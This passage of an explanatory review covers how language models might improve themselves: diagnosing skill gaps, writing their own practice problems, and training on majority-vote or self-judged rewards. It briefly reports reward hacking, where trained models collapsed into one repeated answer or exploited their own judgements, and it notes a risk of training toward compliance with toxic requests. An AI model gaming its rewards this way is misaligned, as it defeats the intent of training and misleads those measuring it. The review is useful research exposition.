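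Some of the model's advantage in prediction doesn't come from learning the document, because it was already ahead of full attention during the first block, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its starting weights can be tuned to the text immediately ahead, since later updates will adapt them to the rest. The lead was small towards the end of a long document. The same design without updates did much worse as documents grew longer, so the updates mostly help the model keep up with full attention while using less computation.

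Updating the weights this way loses details. The researchers hid a short passkey, a number or a long identifier in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. A model with full attention retrieved it in 99%, 86% and 64% of cases, respectively, and the self-updating model in 6%, 5% and 3%. An assistant that absorbed six months of office work this way might learn the firm's style but forget a client's account number, so it would also need notes. The main results measure how well a model predicts the text of books, and nobody has yet shown that the updates teach it a skill, such as following the rules in a manual it has just read.

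Training is the other obstacle, because the rehearsal requires gradients of gradients, which current software handles poorly. Training ran 3.4 times slower than with full attention at 8,000 tokens, the length the researchers used for pretraining. Tandon and colleagues propose starting from an ordinary pretrained model and adding the rehearsal only at the end, but have not tested this.

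## Finding the gap and getting data to fill it

In most of the test-time training experiments, researchers chose the tasks and supplied the practice examples. To improve without its developer, a model would have to identify the gaps in its skills and find its own practice material.

### How a model could notice a gap

The simplest way to find a gap is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed at a task. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models could give well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers the models rated 80% likely to be right were right about 80% of the time. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task, where undiscovered gaps are most likely to be.

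A later study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), also found that all the models tested were overconfident when predicting whether they would succeed at a task. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Most models could still do better than chance at telling the tasks they would pass from those they would fail. For choosing what to practise, this ability to rank tasks matters more than the average level of confidence, because a model that overrates itself by 20 points on every task can still identify its weakest one.

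A model can also attempt the same question several times and compare the answers. If eight attempts at a sum give five different results, the model probably hasn't mastered that kind of sum. This method needs no answer key, but it misses mistakes that the model makes every time. A model that always treats diagonal moves as legal in a tile puzzle could give the same wrong answer all eight times.

Failed checks are stronger evidence, because a lost game or a failed software test shows that an attempt went wrong, whatever the model believed about it. Records of real use would cover more tasks, including some that no benchmark contains. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a developer learns what people use a model for, and what mistakes it makes there, only by deploying it. But a log may show only that a user rewrote an answer, not what was wrong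 with it.

### From failed questions to a diagnosis

A model needs more than a list of failures to know what to practise. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns scored answers into a list of weaknesses. A language model describes the ability each benchmark question tests. Software then groups similar descriptions and splits each group into smaller ones, forming a tree, and a language model labels the branches. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

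A low score on one branch may be bad luck, so the tool tests whether the score is significantly below a threshold that the user sets. Suppose the threshold is 60% and a model gets 50 of 100 questions right. A model with a true success rate of 60% would score that low only about 3% of the time. Getting 5 of 10 right would be weak evidence of a gap, because the same model would score that low 37% of the time. Narrow gaps are therefore hard to confirm without many test questions. The tool also checks the smaller branches, so it doesn't report a weakness in algebra when only abstract algebra is weak.

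Zeng and colleagues had another language model write practice questions and answers aimed at the weaknesses the diagnosis had found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Training Llama on these raised its accuracy on the MATH benchmark 2.5 times as much as training it on the same amount of data written for mathematical reasoning in general.

Some apparent gaps come from faults in the test. In Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The tool found that GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a branch about inclusive and ethical communication. Many prompts in that branch were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. A model that treated every low score as a gap might train itself to comply with toxic requests.

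*EvalTree* needs a benchmark with scored answers. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, instead looked for weaknesses during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers. They counted a problem as a weakness if the model's success rate stayed below 50% in every pass through the data and was falling over time. Other models extracted the concepts behind these problems, recombined them into new problems and worked out the answers. Categories with more failures received more of the 40,000 new problems in the final set.

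Some of the generated problems made no sense. One placed D at the midpoint of BC and then stated that BD was 3 longer than DC, yet it came with the answer 15/2. To remove such problems, Liang and colleagues had the model in training attempt each new problem several times and kept only those with a success rate in a set range, such as 25% to 75%. The model never arrived at 15/2, so the filter would remove that problem.

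Training on the new problems raised average scores across eight benchmarks by 10.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 7.7 points for a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with the same amount of further training on the original problems. These averages use a single run on each of two 30-question AIME exams. Liang and colleagues also report AIME scores averaged over 32 runs, and using those instead reduces the gains to about 8.3 and 4.3 points.

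They also tried a version in which one 14-billion-parameter model did every step itself, including writing, checking and labelling the problems. It gained only 1.2 points, or about 0.4 using the 32-run AIME scores. This model had different earlier training from the other two, so the results aren't directly comparable. But the small gain suggests that much of the benefit in the main experiments came from the other models that wrote the problems and supplied the answers.

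### Searching for existing material

Once a model has identified a gap in its skills, suitable training material may already exist on the web. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways for models to select such material. One example is Craw4LLM, which uses a model to select which web pages to download next for pretraining. It reached over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while visiting 21% of the pages. This reduces the crawling needed for general pretraining, but it doesn't target a particular gap.

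*ALAS* (Atreja, 2025) describes a system that finds gaps in a model's knowledge and gathers training data to fill them. A person names a domain, such as recent versions of the programming language Python. A language model plans a list of topics, searches the web for each one and writes questions and answers with citations. The system fine-tunes a model on these, and another language model grades the fine-tuned model's answers to test questions. For each wrong answer, further training raises the probability of the reference answer relative to the model's own. The planner then revises the list to focus on topics where the model did poorly.

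Atreja reports that accuracy on questions about Python 3.10 to 3.12 rose from about 15% to 90% after two rounds. On recently discovered security flaws, it rose from 0–10% to about 85%. The missing knowledge had to come from outside the model, because the questions the system wrote without searching the web were superficial or wrong, and training on them did not improve factual accuracy.

The evidence for these figures is weak. The tests had 50 questions for Python and 40 for security flaws. The paper describes the test questions as separate from the training questions, but its pseudocode evaluates the model on the training questions. Its introduction still contains the placeholder "XX% → YY%" where a result should be. The starting score is also surprisingly low, given that the paper's example of a model to train is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, 18 months after Python 3.12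 came out. Atreja did not measure whether the model forgot anything.

Even if the figures are right, they mostly show that a model can learn facts. A model might learn from the web what a fork in tic-tac-toe is and still fail to recognize one during a game.

### Selecting practice close to the target

To practise a skill, a model needs tasks that it can attempt and software can check. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) collected about 265,000 such tasks in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. Given a set of target questions, their method selects the most useful tasks from this pool and trains the model on them with reinforcement learning. They call the selected tasks a test-time curriculum.

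The method treats two tasks as similar if the model's internal vectors for them are similar. It favours tasks close to the targets but avoids choosing many that are nearly identical to each other. The model then attempts each selected task 16 times per pass, so two passes through 1,000 tasks take 32,000 attempts.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B without its long-reasoning mode, in per cent. Both training methods used 1,000 tasks from the same pool.

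| Target questions | Before training | After random tasks | After selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.7 | 41.7 | 50.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| MATH500 | 69.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 20.9 | 27.8 | 33.4 |
| CodeElo (programming) | 13.7 | 22.7 | 29.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.6 | 26.0 | 27.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.1 | 56.5 | 58.4 |

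The average rises from 31.3% to 42.2% with random tasks and to 46.6% with selected ones. Practising on random tasks produces most of the gain, and selecting the tasks adds about four points. Hübotter and colleagues report the best smoothed score that each model reached on the target questions during training, so the gains probably look slightly larger than they would be in use.

Selecting tasks helped a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, less. On two of the seven benchmarks, it scored higher after training on random tasks than on selected ones. Hübotter and colleagues suspect that the model had little left to learn from the fixed pool. Like the specialised digit classifiers, the trained models did badly on tasks unrelated to their targets.

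### Inventing problems

A model that can write its own problems doesn't need an existing pool of them. Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains one model both to propose small programming tasks and to solve them. For example, the model might have to predict a program's output for a given input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the right answer. In R-Zero (Huang and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a model, the challenger, writes problems and another copy, the solver, attempts them. Both papers report gains in reasoning without any problems written by people.

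Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this idea in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, using small models with 3 billion parameters. They gave the model one prompt per topic, such as a request for a three-digit arithmetic problem, and no worked examples. The model wrote a problem and attempted it four times. Attempts that matched the most common answer earned a reward, so no answer key was needed. For programming, the model wrote five tests along with each problem, and the reward was the share of tests that its solution passed.

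The model wrote harder problems as training went on. It began with 563 + 247 − 189, and after 20 steps it wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. In one attempt at the second problem, it dropped a fraction and answered 235 instead of about 235.7. If it had made the same mistake in most of its attempts, training would have reinforced the mistake.

The table gives test scores in per cent. In the format-only version, the solver earned a reward for putting its answer in the correct format, whether or not the answer was right.

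| Training | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 44.0 | 32.0 |
| Reward for format only | 82.6 | 55.3 | – |
| Solver trained, problem-writer fixed | 93.4 | 56.3 | 34.3 |
| Both trained | 94.8 | 60.0 | 39.1 |

The multiplication result shows clear learning. On linear equations, about 11 of the 16 points gained came from learning the expected format. In programming, the gain was about nine more problems solved out of 123. Chen and colleagues report the best test score during 100 training steps, averaged over three runs, and choosing the best score favours the trained versions.

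The model learned more when it wrote problems one at a time during training than when it wrote them all in advance. The 6,400 arithmetic problems it wrote in advance were less diverse, even though it had been instructed to vary their difficulty.

Models that practise only on material they invent may also run out of things to learn. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, illustrate this by imagining a person who can interact only with a Python interpreter. This person could learn every detail of Python but not what large software projects contain, because that knowledge doesn't follow from the rules of the language.

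### Building tasks in a real environment

An environment can supply facts and consequences that the model didn't invent. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025), Zhou, Levine and colleagues let an agent explore a set of software tools and write tasks for itself. Each task includes a program that checks the result, an example solution that must pass the check and examples of failure that must not pass it. The agent then trains on the tasks that meet these conditions. This training more than doubled the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B on two tool-use benchmarks.

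Wei and colleagues used real software projects as the environment. Their model received each project with everything needed to run it, but with no list of bugs and no instructions for running the tests. It first had to create a bug, so it explored the project, worked out how to run the tests, broke some of the code, and removed or weakened the tests that would have revealed the damage. The same model then had to repair the project, with those tests as its only description of the problem.

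A bug was usable only if automatic checks showed that tests that passed on the original code failed on the broken code, and that the changes to every file contributed to the failure. The software deleted the project's version history before each repair so that the model couldn't look up the answer. Failed repairs became new bugs, which gave the model practice with its own natural mistakes.

Invented tasks often have no known right answer, but with this method the original code guarantees that at least one correct repair exists. Breaking a program is much easier than repairing it, so a model can create exercises that it can't yet solve reliably.

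The training raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems. Throughout training, the model outscored a version trained on the same projects with problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The model's gains carried over to a format it hadn't practiced, since the benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and the practice bugs came only with tests.

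Creating bugs and repairing them both contributed to the improvement. A model trained only to create bugs got worse, and one trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier runs improved less than one that also kept creating new bugs.

### Neither too easy nor too hard

An invented problem is useful for reinforcement learning only if some attempts succeed and others fail. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $p$, and each attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training compares each attempt with the average reward, which is $p$. A success is therefore $1-p$ above average and a failure is $p$ below it. The average squared difference is

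$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is zero when the model always fails or always succeeds, because the attempts then all have the same result and training has no difference to use. Its slope is $1-2p$, so it peaks at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where it is 0.25. At a success rate of 10%, it is 0.09.

GRPO, the algorithm that Liang and colleagues and Hübotter and colleagues used, also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

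$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ out of $G$. This makes the average update scale with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead, which is flatter but also peaks at $p = 0.5$. A group whose attempts all earn the same reward still provides no learning signal. With eight attempts per problem, the rewards differ within a group 99% of the time at $p = 0.5$, but only 15% of the time at $p = 0.02$.

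A success rate of one half doesn't guarantee that a problem is worth practising. A model guessing coin tosses succeeds half the time, and practice won't improve its guesses. The formula measures how much rewards vary, but practice helps only if that variation depends on something the model can learn.

Systems reward their problem-writers in different ways. R-Zero gives the highest reward when the solver is right half the time. Chen and colleagues give the same reward for any problem on which attempts partly agree, and none if all of them agree or all differ. Absolute Zero favours problems that the solver rarely gets right but doesn't always fail. Wei and colleagues adapted that rule for bugs. If $s$ is the share of successful repairs, a valid bug earns

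$$r = \begin{cases} -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and an invalid one earns −1. One success in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.775, while four in eight give only 0.1. Aiming for bugs that are almost impossible is still a poor strategy, because they often produce no successes at all. With eight attempts, the expected reward is highest for bugs that the solver can repair about 26% of the time.

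In practice, these rewards seem to make little difference. When Wei and colleagues rewarded every valid bug equally, whatever its difficulty, the results were almost as good. They suggest that the model can learn too little from a single noisy number about what made a bug hard. Chen and colleagues' results partly agree. A problem-writer that was never trained still produced most of the gain on multiplication and linear equations, but less than half of it on programming.

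Difficulty does matter. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, easy problems gave the fastest early gains, but progress then stopped, while medium and hard problems kept helping for longer. When Wei and colleagues asked a model for bugs without further guidance, it mostly made trivial one-line changes, and training on these gave the weakest results. Filtering out easy problems or giving better instructions may therefore work better than using rewards to teach the model that writes the problems.

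### A model that writes its own training text and settings

SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) present in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, also lets the model influence how it trains. When it receives new information, the model writes a "self-edit", which contains training text and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. A separate procedure fine-tunes a LoRA on the self-edit and tests the updated model:

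$$\theta' = \text{FineTune}(\theta, E), \qquad r = \text{score}(\theta')$$

where $\theta$ are the current weights, $E$ is the self-edit and $r$ is the reward. The system tries several self-edits, keeps those that improved the test score, and trains the model to write more like them. The model is therefore learning to write material that it learns well from.

In one experiment, the model read short passages and later answered questions about them without seeing the text. Training on the passages alone gave an accuracy of 33.5%. Adding statements the model inferred from each passage raised this to 39.7%, and training the model to write better statements raised it to 47.0%. Training on text written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave 46.3%.

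In the other experiment, the model chose training settings and ways to transform the examples for simple ARC puzzles. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before it learned to write self-edits. A human-designed recipe reached 100%. The researchers tested only eight puzzles, all chosen to be solvable with test-time training, so the result doesn't show how well the method would do on ARC as a whole.

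The main drawback is that the system must fine-tune and test a model to judge each self-edit, which took about 30 to 45 seconds even for these small models. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it trained on new ones. The reward depended on having questions about each passage with known answers. A model that receives a new company handbook will usually have no such questions and answers, though it could try to write them.

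### A worked example: the tile puzzle

Sotala's sliding-tile puzzle has exact rules, so a model that can program could make its own practice data. Its six different tiles can be arranged on the nine-cell grid in 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 60,480 ways.

1. **Write an exact solver.** Starting from the target, the program lists every arrangement one move away, then every new one two moves away, and continues until none are left. The step at which an arrangement first appears is its minimum number of moves. An ordinary laptop can do this in seconds.

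2. **Write a generator.** The program picks a random target and a random start. There are about 3.7 billion such pairs, and larger grids add more.

3. **Write a checker.** It replays each proposed solution, rejects diagonal moves and vanishing tiles, and compares the length with the minimum.

4. **Choose the difficulty.** If the model solves five-move puzzles half the time, it practises on those first and moves to longer ones as it improves.

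5. **Train on the results.** The model attempts the puzzles without the solver, and reinforcement learning favours the attempts that pass.

A mistake in the solver would make all the data wrong, so the model should test it on known cases. For Sotala's own puzzle, the solver should return 15 moves. The method also becomes harder on larger grids. The four-by-four puzzle with fifteen tiles has more than 10 trillion reachable arrangements, which is too many to list, although better search programs can still solve it.

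A model with a working solver has little need to train on the puzzle itself. It can save the program and call it for every sliding-tile puzzle, much as GPT-4o saved and reused its notes on the Game of 24. The program is faster and always right, and using it doesn't risk weakening the model's other skills.

Training would make sense if the practice helped the solver do something it can't do now, such as keeping track of objects in a story. That would be the highest grade of success, but the experiments above give little reason to expect it. Hübotter and colleagues found that gains carried over between related subjects, such as different mathematics benchmarks, but their specialised models did badly on unrelated subjects.

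A model can most easily make perfect data for tasks that a program already solves. For a task such as writing a convincing toddler character, it has neither a solver nor a good check. The most useful cases lie between these extremes, where creating a problem or checking a solution is much easier than solving the problem. In software repair, for example, the model can break working code without knowing how to fix it, and tests can check the repair.

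### What people still choose

Each system automates part of the process and leaves other choices to people.

| System | What people chose or supplied | What models chose or made |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | A benchmark with scored answers and a threshold for weakness | Descriptions of abilities and practice questions |
| Liang and colleagues | Mathematics problems with answers, categories and filters | New problems and their answers |
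| Atreja | The domain, the budget and the standard for mastery | Topics, sources, questions and answers |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Target questions, 265,000 practice tasks and their checks | The measure of similarity used to select tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | The topic, the prompts and the reward rule | Problems and, for programming, tests |
| Wei and colleagues | Software projects, instructions for creating bugs and validity checks | Bugs, tests and repairs |
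| SEAL | Passages or puzzles, test questions and the form of the edits | Training text and some settings |

People always chose the general area to work on. Some systems then found weaknesses within it, but none compared a model's skills across all areas to select, say, board games over security flaws. People also designed the training procedure in every case, although later agents take over some of that work.

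Even a small amount of human work can matter. Chen and colleagues supplied only one prompt per topic, but they had to revise the prompts by hand to get suitable problems and tests in a format their software could read. Wei and colleagues got better bugs by telling the model to delete substantial pieces of code or undo past changes. A stronger model might need less guidance, but these experiments don't show how much less.

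### Practice in simulations that the model builds

Patel's idea of dreaming would extend self-made practice to ordinary jobs. He argues that today's methods can train a skill only if attempts can be checked automatically and the model can repeat the same task thousands of times from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each work on a copy of a software project, but they can't all try the same checkout on Amazon, because the company would block them. Developers can build copies of common websites and office programs, but this currently takes a lot of labour. Patel expects progress on computer use to speed up once AI systems can build accurate copies themselves.

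Elections, court cases and new businesses are much harder to repeat. Results may take months or years, and nobody can replay the same events with one decision changed. Patel cites EfficientZero as a precedent for practising in a simulation instead. The system learned Atari games from about two hours of play, rehearsing many steps in its own model of the game for each step it took in the real one. Patel thinks it would probably beat a human novice given the same two hours.

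The idea remains speculative, and Patel reports no experiment in which a language model improved at office work this way. An Atari game has fixed rules and a score, and EfficientZero could correct its model of the game by playing it. A simulated client would behave as the language model predicts clients do. If the model wrongly predicts that clients welcome long emails, practice would train it to write them. Regular comparison with real clients could correct such errors, but would require the slow and scarce feedback that the simulation was supposed to replace.

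## Telling right from wrong without an answer key

Practice problems are useful only if something separates a model's better attempts from its worse ones. In most of the systems above, the reward came from software tests, known answers or a Python interpreter, but for many skill gaps none of these is available.

### Five kinds of signal

The table lists the signals a model could train on, roughly from strongest to weakest.

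| Signal | Example | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | A program accepts or rejects a mathematical proof | It may check only part of what matters |
| Real outcome | A customer pays, or a court rules | It is slow, rare and partly luck |
| Another model's judgement | A model grades an essay | The judge has tastes that training can exploit |
| Majority vote | 40 of a model's 64 answers agree | The model may keep making one mistake |
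| Confidence | The model gives its own words a high probability | It may be confidently wrong |

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call the last two signals intrinsic because they come entirely from the model being trained. They expect external checks to remain useful for longer, since a compiler applies the same rules however good the model's programs become. Some external checks also take very little computation. Finding a formula whose slope is $x e^x$ takes some skill, but a program can test a proposed formula by measuring its slope at a few points.

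A system that relies on an outside checker can still count as self-improving. Yang and colleagues require only that the loop runs automatically once someone has set it up.

### Rewarding the most common answer

In *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions without using the answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and software takes the most frequent final answer as the label. Solutions that match the label get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, much as in Chen and colleagues' experiment with invented arithmetic problems.

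The model then trains on 32 of the 64 attempts. On the next pass the updated model votes again, so the labels can improve along with the model.

The table shows accuracy before and after training, in per cent. AMC, like AIME, is a school mathematics competition, and GPQA tests science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
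| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | – |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much as when it trained on the true answers to the same questions. Training on one benchmark also raised scores on the others.

Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of the mid-difficulty ones. Its attempts at the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072, and training cut that average to 624. Many of the early attempts may have run long without reaching a usable answer. Accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.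 Zuo and colleagues attribute this difference to the model having too little prior knowledge to learn from harder questions.

### When the vote reinforces a mistake

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer the rest of the time. A vote among 5 attempts picks the right answer about 68% of the time, and a vote among 65 picks it about 95% of the time. If the model instead gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, the vote among 65 picks the wrong answer about 95% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by unlucky sampling from errors that occur because the model's usual answer is wrong. Extra attempts reduce only the first kind.

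Training then makes the winning answer more common. He and colleagues show how this works when training also penalises moving away from the previous version of the model. If the majority answer has probability $p$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, training to the optimum would give it the probability

$$p' = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% would reach 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates are smaller but move in the same direction. The formula is the same whether or not the answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) likewise proves that a majority reward pushes a model towards its most likely answer, right or wrong.

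A correct answer gets no reward if it is in the minority. According to *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this loss is most serious on hard problems. One remedy is to use evidence from outside the model. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a check with a tool can overturn a popular wrong answer before it gains more votes.

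Zuo and colleagues are more optimistic about wrong labels, because a wrong attempt can still get the correct reward. If the true answer is 7 and the vote picks 3, an attempt that answers 5 still correctly earns zero. On AIME 2024, the vote was initially right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because the model started with an accuracy of about 13%, so giving every attempt a zero would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. When a question's label is wrong, every attempt that earns a reward is also wrong.

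### Why training on wrong votes can still help

In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time with a confidence reward. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was right on only three of 25 problems. On the other 22, it made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. Scores on AIME and AMC still rose when they trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong.

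Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how both results can be true. Training on one problem changes the weights used for all of them. In a batch of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own training signal accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A single wrong label therefore does little harm, but many can do a lot if they push the weights in the same direction.

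Random errors don't. Suppose each correct reward $r$ flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 with probability $\varepsilon$. The expected reward becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$$

Training compares each attempt with the group average, which removes the constant $\varepsilon$ from the expected reward, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a reward flips. The expected update keeps its direction, but its size is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. If 30% of the rewards flip, the expected update is 40% as large as it would be with no flips.

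Wilson and colleagues measured this on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In the table, a value of 1 means the reward would, on average, push the model's weights in the same direction as the true answers would, and a negative value means it would push them away from that direction.

| Reward | Agreement with true answers |
|---|---|
| True answers, 20% flipped at random | 1.01 |
| True answers, 20% flipped according to length | 0.29 |
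| True answers, 31% flipped according to length | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 1.00 |
| Judgement of a separate reward model | 0.98 |
| Confidence | 0.90 |
| Length of the response | −0.42 |

Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. The majority vote did better than the reward model here, so the earlier ranking of signals is only a rough guide. The reward model favoured certain kinds of response on every problem, whereas the mistaken votes differed from problem to problem and largely cancelled out. This fits the ReasoningBank experiment, in which random errors by the judge barely affected the notes.

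Majority rewards still worked less well than true answers. Over 20 training steps, majority rewards raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while true answers raised it to 84.5%. All three figures are for majority votes over 64 attempts. The training runs were short and used only a Qwen model, a family that also improves with rewards unrelated to correctness. A larger batch would also not cancel a misconception that affects many problems, such as always treating diagonal moves as legal.

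### What happens when training continues

The easiest way for a model to get a perfect reward for agreement is to give the same answer to every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority rewards on 17,398 competition problems, and it ended up doing nearly this. At first it improved as fast as a model trained on the true answers, and its average score on three other tests roughly doubled. After about 400 to 600 steps, its accuracy began to fall while the reward jumped. The model was now writing nearly random text, followed by the same final answer almost regardless of the question.

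He and colleagues, a team that includes several TTRL authors, looked for settings that would prevent this. The TTRL paper had mentioned "unbounded lifelong learning" on large datasets, but in the later experiments training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Rewards based on confidence also failed. Rewarding the total probability of the text produced very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability, and rewarding low uncertainty produced repetition.

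*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports similar failures in long training runs, except in one small mathematics model, which stayed stable with majority voting. The damage from majority voting may be mostly confined to the subject being trained. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that when a model trained on mathematics with majority voting collapsed, its scores on programming and general knowledge hardly changed, perhaps because it had mainly learned to put a wrong answer in the answer box.

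Whether training collapsed depended heavily on the amount of data. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with up to 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon gives the same answer every time it attempts a given problem, so all attempts earn the same reward and learning stops. This makes majority voting fairly safe for brief practice on a narrow skill gap, but it also limits how much the model can learn.

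Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near peak performance by holding back 1% of the problems with their answers, but this still requires an answer key for about 170 problems. Training only on the easiest third of the problems, which the model can identify from its own votes, delayed the collapse. Taking all labels from the starting model kept training stable and worked about as well as updating the labels during training. However, Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the starting model produced much less of the useful update, so it is unclear how much improvement this remedy sacrifices.

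### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can learn from its own judgement if it recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. Song and colleagues' *Mind the Gap* (2024) gives this idea a measure, the generation-verification gap. The model writes many answers, scores them itself, and keeps those it rates highly. The gap is the resulting change in accuracy:

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the answers it keeps} - \text{accuracy of all its answers}$$

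Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $p$, accepts correct answers with probability $a$ and accepts wrong ones with probability $b$. The accuracy of the answers it keeps is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers right ($p = 0.2$), and accepts 90% of its right answers ($a = 0.9$) and 30% of its wrong ones ($b = 0.3$). Then 43% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 20% of all its answers. The gap is 23 points, so training on the accepted answers should help. If the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero. If it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, the gap is negative and training makes the model worse.

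Hard problems require a much stricter judge. At $p = 0.001$, only 0.3% of the answers kept by the same judge would be correct. To raise that to about 47%, the judge would have to accept only one in every thousand wrong answers. An exact checker can be that strict, but a model acting as the judge usually can't.

The gap also depends on the model and on how it checks its work. *Mind the Gap* reports relative gaps for the Qwen-1.5 models on grade-school mathematics. When the models reasoned in writing before giving a score, the gap rose from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 2.5% at 72 billion, though not at every step. When they made a quick multiple-choice judgement instead, the gap was 7.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and −6.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Newer models may judge better than these old ones, but the example shows that a larger model isn't automatically a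 better judge of its own work.

The measure predicts that self-improvement should work on tasks such as the sliding-tile puzzle, where checking a solution is easier than finding one, but not on obscure facts, because a model that doesn't know someone's birthday can't recognise the right date either. Sotala's toddler character is less obvious. Claude could tell in a fresh chat that its character seemed too old, so it might be able to reward drafts that seem younger. Nobody has tested whether training on that judgement would make the character more convincing or only shorten its sentences.

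He and colleagues had a 1.7-billion-parameter model judge its own solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle like the Game of 24 but with varying targets. The version with instruction training improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Its judgements became less accurate around step 200, as the model learned to exploit them, then recovered. The version without instruction training succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts. Arithmetic is very easy to check, so the result may not apply to tasks where the model's judgement is weaker.

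### A score for every attempt

Self-training is much more likely to work when software can give each attempt a numerical score instead of a pass or fail. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) describe TTT-Discover, a method that trains a model on a single open problem to try to beat the best known solution. One problem was to write the fastest program for a certain calculation on a graphics processor. Incorrect programs scored zero, and correct ones scored higher the faster they ran.

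The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each of 50 steps, it made 512 attempts, starting from earlier solutions, and then updated a LoRA. The method favours starting points that have already led to a good solution, but also tries ones it has rarely used.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, whereas a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore maximised

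$$J_\beta(\theta) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

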